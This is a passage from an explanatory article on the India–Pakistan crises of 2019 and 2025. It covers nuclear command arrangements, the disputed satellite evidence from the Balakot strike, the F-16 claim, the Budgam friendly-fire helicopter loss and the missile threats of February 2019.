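# Disputed claims, false reports and strikes near nuclear command sites in the India–Pakistan crises of 2019 and 2025

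## The two crises and the nuclear command systems behind them

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947. Each governs part of the territory, and a military boundary called the Line of Control divides the two parts. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 2019 and May 2025, India struck Pakistani territory after militant attacks in Indian-administered Kashmir that it blamed on Pakistan, and Pakistan hit back both times. *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction of the later fighting by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, counts these as the only two occasions on which one nuclear-armed state had used air power on the territory of another.

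India and Pakistan both claimed success in each crisis, and both made claims that outside analysts could not confirm. The order of the main events is much less disputed.

### The crises in outline

The February 2019 crisis ran for a little over two weeks, though the exchange of air attacks took up only two days of it.

- **14 February 2019:** A suicide bomber kills 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir.
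- **26 February:** Indian aircraft drop bombs near Balakot, in Pakistan.
- **27 February:** Pakistan responds from the air, shoots down an Indian jet and captures its pilot. Reports of missile threats follow overnight.
- **1 March:** Pakistan returns the pilot to India.

Good sources differ slightly even on this outline. *Night of Murder*, an essay by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis on how close the crisis came to nuclear war, gives 46 dead at Pulwama. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) says the pilot went home "a week later", but he crossed back two days after his capture.

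The May 2025 conflict was shorter and much larger.

- **22 April 2025:** Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir.
- **23–24 April:** India suspends the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share. Pakistan answers that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.
- **7 May:** Shortly after midnight India opens Operation Sindoor, its name for the campaign, with strikes on what it describes as terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. An air battle follows.
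- **8–9 May:** Indian drones attack air defence sites in Pakistan. The two armies exchange heavy fire along the Line of Control.
- **10 May:** Before dawn India strikes a string of Pakistani airbases, among them Nur Khan, near the capital. Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles at India. By evening a ceasefire is in place.

The Stimson Center estimates that fewer than 200 people died in those four days, perhaps most of them along the Line of Control. The weapons had changed more than the death toll suggests. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India for the first time, and both attacked with drones. Radar operators and commanders on each side therefore had to identify weapons they had not faced in 2019.

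### Who decides on nuclear use

India and Pakistan each have a National Command Authority (NCA), headed by the prime minister, that decides on nuclear use. India made its arrangement public in January 2003. The prime minister chairs a Political Council, which alone can authorise nuclear use, and the national security adviser chairs an Executive Council, which advises the Political Council and carries out its orders. An Indian commentary, The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, describes India's system as firmly civilian.

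Pakistan's NCA brings senior civilians and military officers together under the prime minister. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), carries out most of the NCA's work. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Strategic Plans Division (SPD)*, command reforms between 1999 and 2001 created the division, and a three-star army general heads it. The SPD plans nuclear operations, directs weapon development, storage and budgets, controls where nuclear forces move and deploy, and would carry out an NCA decision to use them. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former SPD director, wrote in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* that a 2010 law gave legal and practical authority over nuclear matters to the SPD and the joint headquarters it belongs to, on the prime minister's behalf.

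So a civilian formally makes the decision, but through an organisation that soldiers run. The SPD's offices are unusually sensitive because the people there know where the weapons are and can order them moved. That is why the strike on Nur Khan, a little over a kilometre away, drew so much attention.

Pakistan has since rebuilt part of this structure. During both crises, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a four-star officer, was the arsenal's senior military manager. In November 2025 the 27th Constitutional Amendment abolished that post and made Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief, Chief of Defence Forces as well. It also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, which brings the strategic forces of the army, navy and air force under one operational headquarters. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Syed Aamer Raza to the new post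 on 24 July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026).

Parliament was slower to amend the law on the NCA itself. Both houses passed an amending bill on 20 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The text, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), replaces each mention of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the old law with the army chief in his new double role. It also adds the new strategic commander to the NCA's members and backdates both changes to 27 November 2025. Reports of the vote do not mention the president's assent, so it is unconfirmed whether the bill has become law.

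Commentators disagree about how much this matters. The Wire argues that the amendment centralises nuclear authority in Munir and puts him at the head of the new command. A defence of the change in Asia Times holds that nothing fundamental has changed, because the prime minister still chairs the NCA and the SPD is still its secretariat. The second view is stronger on the legal text, since the August bill leaves the prime minister's chairmanship alone, and Raza, not Munir, heads the command. But Dawn's *President approves Nishan-i-Imtiaz for new strategic command chief* (2026) explains that the prime minister must pick the commander from serving army generals, on the recommendation of the Chief of Defence Forces. Munir therefore has a large say in who runs the forces, as well as a seat among the leaders who would decide on their use.

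### Warheads and declared policy

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that India had about 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026. It counts 12 of India's warheads as deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and none of Pakistan's.

These numbers are rough because Pakistan has never published the size of its stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues say they have less confidence in their estimate for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear-armed states. Their estimate is also 170, but it is not fully independent of SIPRI's, since Kristensen and Korda have for years written SIPRI's chapters on nuclear forces. The figure depends heavily on judgement. If Pakistan had turned all its weapon-grade uranium and plutonium into simple warheads, it could in theory have between 308 and 569. The researchers settle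 on a lower number because Pakistan probably holds some material in reserve and does not have enough launchers for several hundred weapons.

The two countries differ more in declared policy than in numbers. India pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. Its 2003 policy allows their use only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, though it keeps open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to a major chemical or biological attack. Pakistan makes no such pledge. Its officials were deliberately vague on the point for years, until Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who used to run the SPD and now advises the NCA, told a seminar in May 2024, "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy."

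The refusal has a military purpose. Pakistani planners worry about "cold start", an alleged Indian plan to push quickly into Pakistan with conventional forces and stop short of whatever would bring a nuclear response. Kidwai has described the expected attack as eight or nine brigades moving within two to four days. Pakistan responded by building short-range, low-yield nuclear weapons such as the Nasr missile, so that India could not count on keeping a conventional attack below the nuclear threshold. The threat works only if India does not know exactly where that threshold lies. This also means that an Indian commander choosing conventional targets in Pakistan cannot be sure which strikes would cross it.

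Some analysts doubt that India's pledge would hold in a severe crisis. Lewis cites Clary and the political scientist Vipin Narang, who saw a "flirtation with preemptive counterforce" in Indian debate. Preemptive counterforce would mean striking Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan could fire them. Indian critics answered that the two had misread and cherry-picked their evidence. Lewis sides with Clary and Narang, but he also points out that, whoever is right, outsiders cannot agree on India's basic approach. Pakistani planners may not be sure of it either, and they have good reason to assume the worst.

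### Why time is short

Lewis calculates that a Shaheen ballistic missile fired from inside Pakistan would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes. A Pralay, an Indian short-range ballistic missile, would reach Islamabad in under six. A flatter trajectory would shorten both flight times. A Soviet intercontinental missile needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and American planners considered even that very little time.

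Warning and assessment both have to fit into those minutes. *Warning* means detecting an attack that is coming or under way and telling the people who must decide, as when a radar crew detects a missile launched from Pakistan and the report reaches the Indian prime minister. *Assessment* means judging what an event was, who caused it, what it damaged and what the attacker intended, as when officials hear of an explosion at an airbase and must work out whether the target was the base or the nearby headquarters. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that even the warning would reach either prime minister before the missile landed, and assessment would come afterwards, if the people responsible for it were still alive.

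The seven minutes start only with a launch, and a crisis can last much longer. Twelve days passed between the Pulwama bombing and the Balakot airstrike, and fifteen between the Pahalgam attack and the first strikes of Operation Sindoor. But the short warning time may matter most before any launch, because a leader who cannot count on hearing of an attack in time has to decide beforehand whether to disperse weapons, trust that enough of them would survive, or strike first.

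Lewis worries most about one side striking first. He argues that India might feel pressure to hit Pakistan's missiles while they were still in their garrisons or, more likely in his view, to attempt *decapitation*, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order nuclear use. For example, India might fire missiles at Pakistan's political leaders before they could order their forces to disperse.

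Samar Mubarik Mund, a former head of Pakistan's National Defence Complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan kept each warhead in three or four parts at separate places and would assemble it only at the last moment. If that still holds, Pakistan could not respond to a missile within seven minutes. It would need to start preparing well before, and India or the United States might see the preparations and interpret them as the start of an attack. Kidwai's 2024 reference to an "operationally ready" capability does not fit easily with Mund's account. SIPRI's estimate that Pakistan has no deployed warheads fits it better, but the public evidence is not enough to establish current practice.

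Conventional and nuclear forces are also hard to tell apart. A weapon, aircraft or base is *dual-capable* if it can serve either kind of mission. Pakistan's air-launched Ra'ad cruise missile, for instance, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. *Entanglement* is the wider problem of conventional and nuclear forces sharing sites, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one can threaten the other. On 10 May 2025, India used conventional weapons to strike the airbase at Sargodha, which houses F-16s to which analysts had earlier attributed a nuclear role. SIPRI, which uses the term mainly for the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional missiles, calls entanglement one of the most destabilising developments in nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues use satellite images heavily but still often cannot tell whether a Pakistani base has a nuclear mission, a conventional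 one or both.

All of this makes *inadvertent escalation* easier, in which one side acts deliberately but does not know that it is crossing the other's red line. Lewis's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington did not know that Soviet nuclear weapons were already in Cuba. Because of those weapons, an American invasion would almost certainly have met a nuclear response. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time, learned this thirty years later.

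### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion about the 2019 and 2025 crises comes from failing to distinguish between what happened, what each government believed at the time, and what officials told the public.

In 2019, a Pakistani official used news of a meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority (NCA) as a barely veiled threat, telling India: "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means and what it constitutes." On 10 May 2025, after the airbase strikes, reports said that Sharif had convened the NCA. Pakistan's defence minister then played down the nuclear danger on television and denied that any meeting had taken place. These public statements contradict each other, and it is still unclear whether the NCA met. It is even less clear what Pakistan's leaders believed. They may have thought nuclear use had come closer, or they may have wanted others to think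 so. The Stimson Center paper describes earlier crises in which Pakistan seems to have aimed nuclear signals mainly at Washington.

Clary follows CNN's chronology, in which Vice President Vance telephoned Prime Minister Modi at about noon in Washington on 9 May (9:30 p.m. in India) to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. India struck Nur Khan about five hours later, and news of the NCA meeting came later still, so neither can have prompted the call. This timing contradicts some accounts, which say that the escalation on the night of 9–10 May frightened the Trump administration into stepping in.

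## Balakot and the air battle of February 2019: disputed damage and mistaken identity

At about 3:30 a.m. on 26 February 2019, Indian Mirage 2000 jets dropped heavy bombs near a hilltop madrasa (religious school) outside the village of Jaba in northern Pakistan. The raid is named after Balakot, a town about 10 kilometres to the north. India and Pakistan both say that the jets dropped bombs, but they have never agreed on what the bombs hit.

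India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, gave the official account that day in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019* (2019). He said the raid had hit the biggest training camp of Jaish-e-Mohammad (JeM), the group that had claimed the Pulwama bombing, and had killed "a very large number" of militants, trainers and commanders. He gave no count and said the government was still "awaiting further details". *India-Pakistan Standoff* (Sevea, 2019) traces a figure of more than 300 dead to Indian media citing unnamed officials, and "over 250" to a rally speech by Amit Shah, president of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The air force chief, B.S. Dhanoa, said his service counted targets, not casualties.

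Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, had already announced the raid on Twitter early that morning. He said Pakistani fighters chased off the Indian jets, whose pilots dumped their bombs on an empty wooded hillside, damaging no buildings and killing nobody. He posted photographs of the woods and of bomb fragments.

Ghafoor's account is easier to check with satellite images than Gokhale's, because a single collapsed roof would have refuted it. Gokhale's claim was about deaths, which satellite images cannot show. They could only show whether bombs had hit the buildings where the militants supposedly slept.

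### The satellite images

In *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* (2019), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an open-source investigation team at the Atlantic Council in Washington, began with Ghafoor's photographs. It matched tail fins in one picture to the SPICE-2000, an Israeli kit that turns an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb into a guided glide bomb. It then located the site by matching tree clusters and rooftops in local video to satellite views, and compared images from the satellite company Planet taken on 25 and 27 February, before and after the raid. The only change was in the woodland, about 100 metres from the nearest buildings. DFRLab did not give the resolution of these images. It conceded that low resolution or tree cover could hide damage, but thought this very unlikely.

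Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) separately analysed a Planet image taken on the morning of 27 February, also without stating its resolution. Healthy vegetation stands out in such images, so he looked for places where it had disappeared. He reported in The Wire finding three impact areas 150 to 200 metres from the edge of the facility, and said they matched local journalists' photographs of craters. He saw no damage to the buildings and judged India's claim of a very large number of deaths "likely false".

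The following week, Reuters obtained a sharper Planet image, taken on 4 March, that showed details as small as 72 centimetres. Its report, reprinted in The Express Tribune as *Indian claims of Balakot airstrike debunked by international media* (2019), describes at least six buildings standing and a site that looked virtually the same as in a picture from April 2018. Jeffrey Lewis checked this image and three others taken within hours of it and found no evidence of bomb damage. He and his colleague Dave Schmerler said that bombs of the size Indian officials had described would have left obvious marks on the buildings.

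That image was taken six days after the raid, which left time for repairs. The WorldView-2 satellite had already photographed the site on 27 February, the day after the raid, at a resolution of 50 centimetres. *Satellite Imagery confirms India missed target in Pakistan airstrike* (2019), published by European Space Imaging, which distributed the earlier picture, reports no scorching, no large holes in the roofs and no stress to the surrounding vegetation.

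Vinayak Bhat, a retired Indian army colonel who had specialised in satellite intelligence, reached a different view in ThePrint. He also used an image from 4 March, which he called high-resolution without giving a figure. He pointed to four dark spots on the main building's metal roof and suggested that bombs might have pierced it there and that someone might have patched and repainted it afterwards. Two blocks of tents visible in an earlier picture had also gone. But he found the walls intact and thought the damage might be less than the government had claimed. Because a full SPICE-2000 bomb would have blown such a tin-roofed building to pieces, he proposed that India had used a smaller one.

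Other writers on the Indian side soon cast doubt on this reading. Sameer Joshi, a former Indian fighter pilot, believed that the raid had succeeded and defended it in ThePrint's *New Balakot images show 3 clear IAF Spice 2000 bomb holes*. But after comparing pictures taken at different hours, he concluded that the marks on the main hall might be permanent features of the roof. Air force sources then told him that they had never targeted the hall and that the bombs were SPICE-2000s, which ruled out Bhat's smaller weapon. The four spots are therefore not evidence of a hit, and the missing tents are weak evidence because Bhat himself allowed that someone could have taken them down.

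Some of the imagery was misleading. The Indian channel Zee News broadcast a picture of a roofless building as proof of the strike. Fact-checkers at Alt News traced it to Zoom Earth, a website that was showing older pictures from Microsoft's Bing maps.

### Could the bombs have gone through the roofs?

Air force officers responded to the images by telling the broadcaster NDTV that the Mirages had carried six SPICE-2000s and dropped five, all of a "penetrator" type that breaks through a roof and explodes at a set depth inside. They said the blast from such a bomb would kill the people in a room but need not bring the building down. By their account, three bombs went into a hostel for trainees, one into a hostel for senior members and one into a guest house. NDTV's *What Unreleased Satellite Images Of The Balakot Strikes Show* (2019) describes a black-and-white satellite photograph of the trainees'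 hostel, which the government had not released, showing three holes in a sloping roof, each labelled as 1 metre across.

This reply raises a real problem in *battle damage assessment*, the use of images, signals and reports to estimate what a strike destroyed. Agarkhedkar, in *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment*, notes that as early as the Second World War, American analysts had trouble assessing damage from bombs that exploded well below the roof. His best modern example is a hangar at Syria's T-4 airbase, which Israel struck in April 2018. From outside, the hangar seemed mostly intact, with only a few panels missing, but photographs from inside showed almost complete destruction. An analyst with only an overhead picture would have badly underestimated the damage.

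The public images are too coarse to confirm the holes or rule them out. Joshi expected the holes to be 50 to 80 centimetres wide. A hole that size covers one or two pixels in the WorldView-2 picture, which has a resolution of 50 centimetres, and about one in the Reuters picture. A dark pixel on a tin roof might be a hole, a stain or a vent. European Space Imaging saw no large holes in the WorldView-2 picture, but Joshi studied the same picture and was convinced that he could see three, along with a slight shift in the roof. He also wrote that a 30-centimetre image would give a much clearer answer. Damage-detection software working from the same pixels would have no better basis for deciding whether the holes were there.

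The blast is harder to explain away. Joshi's sources put the explosive charge at 70 to 80 kilograms of TNT, in a heavy steel case. To estimate the pressure from such a charge in an enclosed space he used a standard formula:

Δp = 2410 × (m/V)^0.72

Here *m* is the mass of explosive in kilograms, *V* is the volume of the space in cubic metres, and the result is in kilopascals. Joshi assumed that about 14 kilopascals would collapse a building not made of concrete. For an 80-kilogram charge exploding at floor level, he calculated 19.28 kilopascals, which he accepted would probably have brought the building down. He argued that the walls were still standing because the bomb had buried itself 3.5 metres deep in rock before exploding, which muffled the blast.

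Joshi's measurements make this explanation weaker than he suggests. He describes the main hall as 30 by 30 metres and up to 8 metres high, or at most 7,200 cubic metres. For that volume the formula gives about 94 kilopascals, nearly five times his figure. He describes the two-storey building where the trainees lived as 12 by 10 by 8 metres, for which the formula gives about 400 kilopascals, almost thirty times his threshold for collapse. NDTV's sources said three bombs hit that building. Doors, windows and several metres of rock would all lower the pressure, perhaps by a lot. But some of the gas would have escaped through a thin metal roof, and a 50-centimetre image should show a torn or lifted roof.

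ASPI's researchers reached a similar judgement in *India's strike on Balakot*, published on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist. They argued that even a bomb with a reduced charge would have left identifiable damage, and that the roofs in the WorldView-2 image were conspicuously intact.

Indian officials said they had better evidence. According to Agarkhedkar, the air force gave the government twelve images made with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and works through cloud. Officials showed some of these to journalists but did not publish them. Their accounts also varied. In one version, reported by Scroll.in, the radar images showed the roofs missing the day after the raid, and other evidence showed them back in place two days later. Missing roofs would be very different damage from three one-metre holes. WorldView-2 also photographed the buildings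 the day after the raid, with their roofs on. Either someone had replaced the roofs within hours, or the officials had misread the radar.

An overhead image taken after the raid could have shown a fallen wall, a burnt roof, debris, a crater or a large enough hole. It could not have shown, at any resolution, how many people had been inside or how many of them died. That would take other evidence, such as the crew reports, weapon video, informants and intercepted signals that Agarkhedkar lists. Indian technical intelligence had reportedly counted about 300 active mobile phones at the site before the raid, and he points out that if most had gone silent afterwards, that would have been a strong sign of deaths. The count from before the raid reached the press, but it shows at most that people were there.

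The witnesses also contradict one another. Swami (2019), in *Unpacking row over IAF strikes in Balakot, satellite data*, cites the Italian journalist Francesca Marino, whose anonymous sources said they saw up to 35 bodies taken from the site and that one building had been flattened. Villagers told Reuters that the madrasa had closed in June 2018 and that the bombs had fallen among trees. Joshi took a statement by a brother of JeM's leader as confirmation that bombs had hit the complex. Sevea describes a recording attributed to the group in which the speaker acknowledges the attack but says nobody died. The claim that a building was flattened is especially hard to accept because it conflicts with the satellite images and with the air force's own description of a bomb that leaves buildings standing.

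### Why the bombs might have missed

If the bombs landed in the woods, they missed by 100 metres or more, which needs explaining because the weapon's typical error is 3 metres. Ruser first considered whether India had missed on purpose, to show that it could strike inside Pakistan without causing deaths that would force a reply, but he later changed his mind. In the ASPI article, he and his two co-authors noted that three bombs had missed by similar distances and in virtually the same direction, which suggested that the same mistake had affected all three.

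They suggested that the bombs missed because of an error in height. Satellite navigation measures height from a smooth model of the Earth, while many maps measure it from mean sea level. In north-eastern Pakistan the two differ by about 33 metres. If the planners mixed them up, each bomb would have flown accurately to a point 33 metres above its building and then continued into the slope beyond.

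How far the bomb would continue depends on its angle of descent. On level ground, the miss is the height error divided by the tangent of that angle, so a 33-metre error gives a miss of about 57 metres at 30 degrees but only 6 metres at 80 degrees. The miss is longer if the ground slopes down beyond the target. With the same height error, a bomb descending at 30 degrees would land 150 metres away if the ground there were about 54 metres lower than the target. ASPI's explanation therefore works for bombs that glided in at a fairly shallow angle over a steep hillside, but not for bombs that came almost straight down.

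Bhat challenged this part of ASPI's analysis in a rebuttal for ThePrint, arguing that the tall trees around the camp would have required an angle of at least 80 degrees. He wrote that the SPICE-2000 also compares the view ahead with stored pictures of its target, so a wrong coordinate alone should not have made it miss. He complained that ASPI had changed its assumed targets without explanation. When he extended ASPI's flight paths back 60 kilometres, two of the jets ended up 45 kilometres apart, much too far to be in formation.

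These are serious objections to ASPI's theory of the cause, though some depend on Bhat's own assumptions. ASPI thought the air force had probably not used picture matching, because it takes a great deal of preparation, and Bhat offered no record of the angle. ASPI's researchers also said their theory might be wrong. Bhat's objections don't change the evidence that the holes are in the woods. Bhat had earlier suggested that Pakistani soldiers dug and burned them, but ground photographs, infrared images and the WorldView-2 picture all show the damage in the same places, and the vegetation was gone by the morning after the raid.

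India says five bombs fell, but ASPI located three impact areas and witnesses quoted by Reuters described four craters. That leaves one or two bombs unaccounted for, so the craters alone do not prove that every bomb missed. The craters and the intact roofs together make it likely that most or all did, for reasons that only the Indian air force could know.

### Six weeks to reach the school

Pakistan could have settled much of this within days by letting people into the school. Ghafoor invited ambassadors, defence attachés and United Nations observers on the day of the raid, then said the weather did not permit travel. Reporters quickly reached the craters below the school, some of them that same day, but not the school itself. On 7 March security officials stopped a Reuters team on the path up the hill, the third time in nine days that the agency's reporters had been blocked. According to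 the team's report in The Wire, it could see the building only from below, about 100 metres away. It saw undamaged pine trees and no sign of damage, but described its assessment as very limited. By then the military's press office had called off two organised visits. An Indian foreign ministry spokesman said the refusals showed that Pakistan had "plenty to hide", according to The Daily Star.

The army took foreign journalists and diplomats to the school on 10 April, 43 days after the raid. They saw the main building and had less than half an hour there. According to The Free Press Journal's *Pakistan takes media on tour of Balakot seminary* (2019), a BBC correspondent on the trip thought the structure looked neither damaged nor newly built, and the officials in charge told the group not to speak to residents for too long. Agarkhedkar cites reports that tarpaulins covered some areas. One Western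 diplomat, quoted in SabrangIndia's *Journalists, diplomats visit Pakistani madrasa that India claims was hit*, did not believe bombs had hit the site but could not be "100 percent" sure.

The delay could indicate a cover-up, but the army may also have wanted to keep foreigners from looking closely at a school linked to JeM, regardless of the damage. The image of 27 February is better evidence than the tour because Pakistan did not control the image and had only a day to alter the site before it was taken.

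### The F-16

On 27 February Pakistan struck back across the Line of Control. It said it had deliberately hit open ground, while India said the bombs had fallen inside military installations. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. Neither side disputes that loss, but Pakistan also claimed to have shot down an Indian Su-30, and India claimed that Varthaman had shot down a Pakistani F-16 before he was hit.

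The F-16 claim mattered beyond the count of aircraft lost, because the jets were American-built and using them against India might have broken the terms on which Pakistan bought them. Pakistan said no F-16s had taken part. The next day Indian officers showed reporters a piece of an AIM-120C-5, an American air-to-air missile. The War Zone's *We Cut Through The Conflicting Claims And Misinformation Surrounding India's Strikes* (2019) points out that no other Pakistani aircraft can carry it. The fragment is good evidence that F-16s were in the fight, but it does little to show that one crashed, because a fired missile leaves the same debris whether or not the jet returns safely.

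In March, India's foreign ministry cited eyewitness accounts and electronic evidence to support its claim of a shoot-down, according to The Wire. India's lack of wreckage is weak evidence against the claim, because the jet would have fallen on Pakistan's side of the Line of Control.

In early April two senior US defence officials told Lara Seligman of the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that American personnel had recently counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. One of them said that Pakistan had invited the count, according to *India didn't shoot down Pakistani F-16* (2019), an Agence France-Presse dispatch in SpaceWar. Both officials were anonymous, and Washington had an interest in calming the dispute. Even so, a count of aircraft on the ground is more direct evidence than the account of a pilot who may have glimpsed his target for a few seconds in a dogfight. Seligman suggested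 that Varthaman might have locked on to an F-16, fired, and sincerely believed that he had hit it. On this evidence Pakistan probably lost no F-16, and was probably wrong to say that none had flown.

Pakistan's second victory is no better supported. The Strategist's *Delivering the message* found no independent corroboration for either the Su-30 or the F-16.

### The helicopter over Budgam

During the same battle the Indian air force lost a second aircraft, a Mi-17 transport helicopter, to an Indian missile. It crashed at Budgam, near Srinagar in Indian-administered Kashmir, killing all six people on board and a civilian on the ground. In early March The War Zone found nothing to confirm the rumour that friendly fire had brought down the helicopter, and mentioned that rumour in the same sentence as a tale that Pakistani villagers had lynched the crew of the lost F-16.

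An air force court of inquiry worked out what had happened, and its findings reached the public mostly through unnamed officials. The following sequence is pieced together from their accounts.

1. **The alert.** On the morning of 27 February Indian radar detected about 25 Pakistani jets. The air force sounded an air defence alert over the region and activated a missile battery, according to The Kashmir Monitor. The battery was an Israeli-made Spyder system guarding the Srinagar airbase.
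2. **The recall.** The Mi-17 took off from Srinagar at around 10 a.m. With the air battle under way, air traffic control told it to return. A senior defence ministry official later said that controllers should have sent it to a safer zone, according to The Wire. They had directed it back towards a base that was expecting an attack.
3. **The missing signal.** Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which transmits a coded signal so that their own side's radar operators can recognise them. The inquiry found that the helicopter's set was switched off. It also found "vital gaps" in communication between the ground staff and the crew, as The Wire reported that August.
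4. **The wider radar picture.** The air force's command network, which combines tracks from many radars, had not marked the helicopter as hostile.
5. **The order.** The battery took the helicopter for an enemy aircraft. Pubby (2019), in *Budgam chopper incident*, reports that investigators were examining the role of a senior officer who had ordered the launch. The crew received no warning and took no defensive measures.
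6. **The crash.** The helicopter came down within ten minutes of taking off, according to The Week (2020).

If a radar operator gets no friendly signal, the aircraft is unidentified. It may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with its equipment off. The people at Srinagar appear to have treated "unidentified" as "hostile", although others in the same air force had information that should have stopped them. Air traffic control had just been talking to the crew, and the command network had not classed the helicopter as a threat. Judging by the published findings, either the people who knew what the aircraft was did not tell the people who fired, or the officer who gave the order did not wait for that information.

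The whole flight lasted less than ten minutes, and the decision to fire took up only part of that. The people at the base may have had more time than they felt they did, because the dogfight was around 100 kilometres away and a transport helicopter moves far more slowly than a fighter. Its speed should have raised doubts, though a slow aircraft approaching the base might also have been a drone. The warning was sound, because Pakistani jets really were attacking, but the assessment failed. The warning made that mistake more likely because everyone at the base was expecting an enemy.

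Sources told ThePrint that the inquiry blamed two officers, the base's chief operations officer and its senior air traffic control officer, and called the crash the result of "system failure". That description fits the evidence, because switching on the identification set, a different instruction from the control tower or a telephone call to the battery might each have saved the helicopter.

India took more than seven months to confirm officially that its own missile had shot down the helicopter. Shukla (2019), in *India downing own helicopter*, reported on 4 May, during India's general election, that the inquiry had already conclusively established that an Indian missile was responsible, and that the air force had been told to withhold the findings. Later that month, The Pioneer reported that the air force had removed the commander of the Srinagar base. Air Chief Marshal Rakesh Kumar Bhadauria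 confirmed the error on 4 October, in his first week as head of the air force. "It was our mistake that our missile hit our chopper," he told reporters, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *India Air Force chief admits ‘big mistake’ to shoot down own chopper* (2019).

The delay hid an embarrassment, but the error could have had worse consequences on the day. With Pakistani jets in the air and a helicopter burning near Srinagar, Indian leaders had good reason to suspect Pakistan. If they had acted on that suspicion, they would have retaliated for seven deaths that their own side had caused.

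### Why neither government settled the facts

Both governments had evidence they could have released. India had its radar images, and Pakistan controlled the hilltop. Military secrecy partly explains why they were reluctant to release it, but both also stood to gain from leaving the dispute unresolved.

Modi repeatedly celebrated the raid at election rallies as proof that he would take the fight to the militants. An exact account of the damage would have made that harder unless it matched the numbers his party was already using. Sevea writes that Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, and its generals wanted to persuade Pakistanis that Indian jets had not exposed a failing in their defences and that their air force was India's equal. An account in which the bombs fell in an empty wood suited both purposes. It also made it easier for Pakistan to aim its own response at open ground, or to say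 that it had.

The same arrangement had worked in September 2016. India announced that its soldiers had raided militant bases across the Line of Control, and Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, so it did not have to respond. An essay for the Stimson Center on the lessons of 2019 concludes that a crisis in which both sides can claim victory may be the best outcome available.

The ambiguity damaged India's credibility. Swami warned within days that unless the government released its proof, people would conclude that it had exaggerated the strikes for political gain. The ambiguity also did less visible harm to both countries. In 2020 Bhadauria said Balakot had shown that India could use air power against Pakistan and still control escalation. The same year Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the SPD, said Pakistan's nuclear weapons had deterred India from going beyond "a single unsuccessful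 airstrike". Each man drew a general rule about nuclear risk from his own side's version of a disputed event, and both rules pointed towards a harder response next time.

When India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir on 7 May 2025, it quickly released video and declassified satellite images of the attacks. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this release as a lesson learned from Balakot.

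## The missile threats of 27–28 February 2019

By the afternoon of 27 February 2019, Pakistan was holding Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, and videos of him bloodied, handcuffed and blindfolded were spreading on social media. That night, Pakistani officials warned foreign diplomats that India was about to fire missiles, Pakistan threatened to fire more in return, and American officials phoned both capitals into the early hours. Neither side fired, and it is still disputed whether either meant to. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, a campaign speech and participants' memoirs.

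### The night, hour by hour

*Pulwama*, a chapter of Ajay Bisaria's memoirs, gives the fullest timetable. Bisaria was India's high commissioner (ambassador) to Pakistan, but he was in Delhi that night because his government had recalled him after the bombing. His account of events in Islamabad is second-hand, from a diplomat of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council who spoke to him later.

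At 4 p.m. the American, British and French ambassadors in Islamabad were discussing the crisis at the US embassy when Pakistan's foreign ministry asked them to come in at 5 p.m. At 5:45 Tehmina Janjua, the ministry's top official, interrupted their meeting to read out a message she had just received from the army. The army warned that India had nine missiles pointed at Pakistan and could launch them at any time that day. It also said the Indian navy had taken up a threatening posture. Janjua asked the ambassadors to report this to their capitals and to urge India not to escalate. One ambassador suggested that Pakistan tell India directly.

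About half an hour later, India's foreign ministry issued a press release demanding Varthaman's immediate and safe return. It added that Pakistan "would be well advised" to make sure he came to no harm.

That evening Ajit Doval, Modi's national security adviser, spoke on a secure line to Asim Munir, who then headed Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence agency (ISI) and is now the army chief. An Indian government source and a Western diplomat told Reuters about the call for an investigation published in March 2019 and carried by VOA. Doval said the pilot's capture would not make India back off from its campaign against militants and, according to the Indian source, that India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat in Islamabad said India had threatened to fire six missiles at targets inside Pakistan, but they did not specify who had delivered the threat or to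 whom. The minister said Pakistan replied, "if you will fire one missile, we will fire three."

Reuters does not give the time of Doval's call. If he called after 5:45, Pakistan's army must have received its warning about nine missiles from another source.

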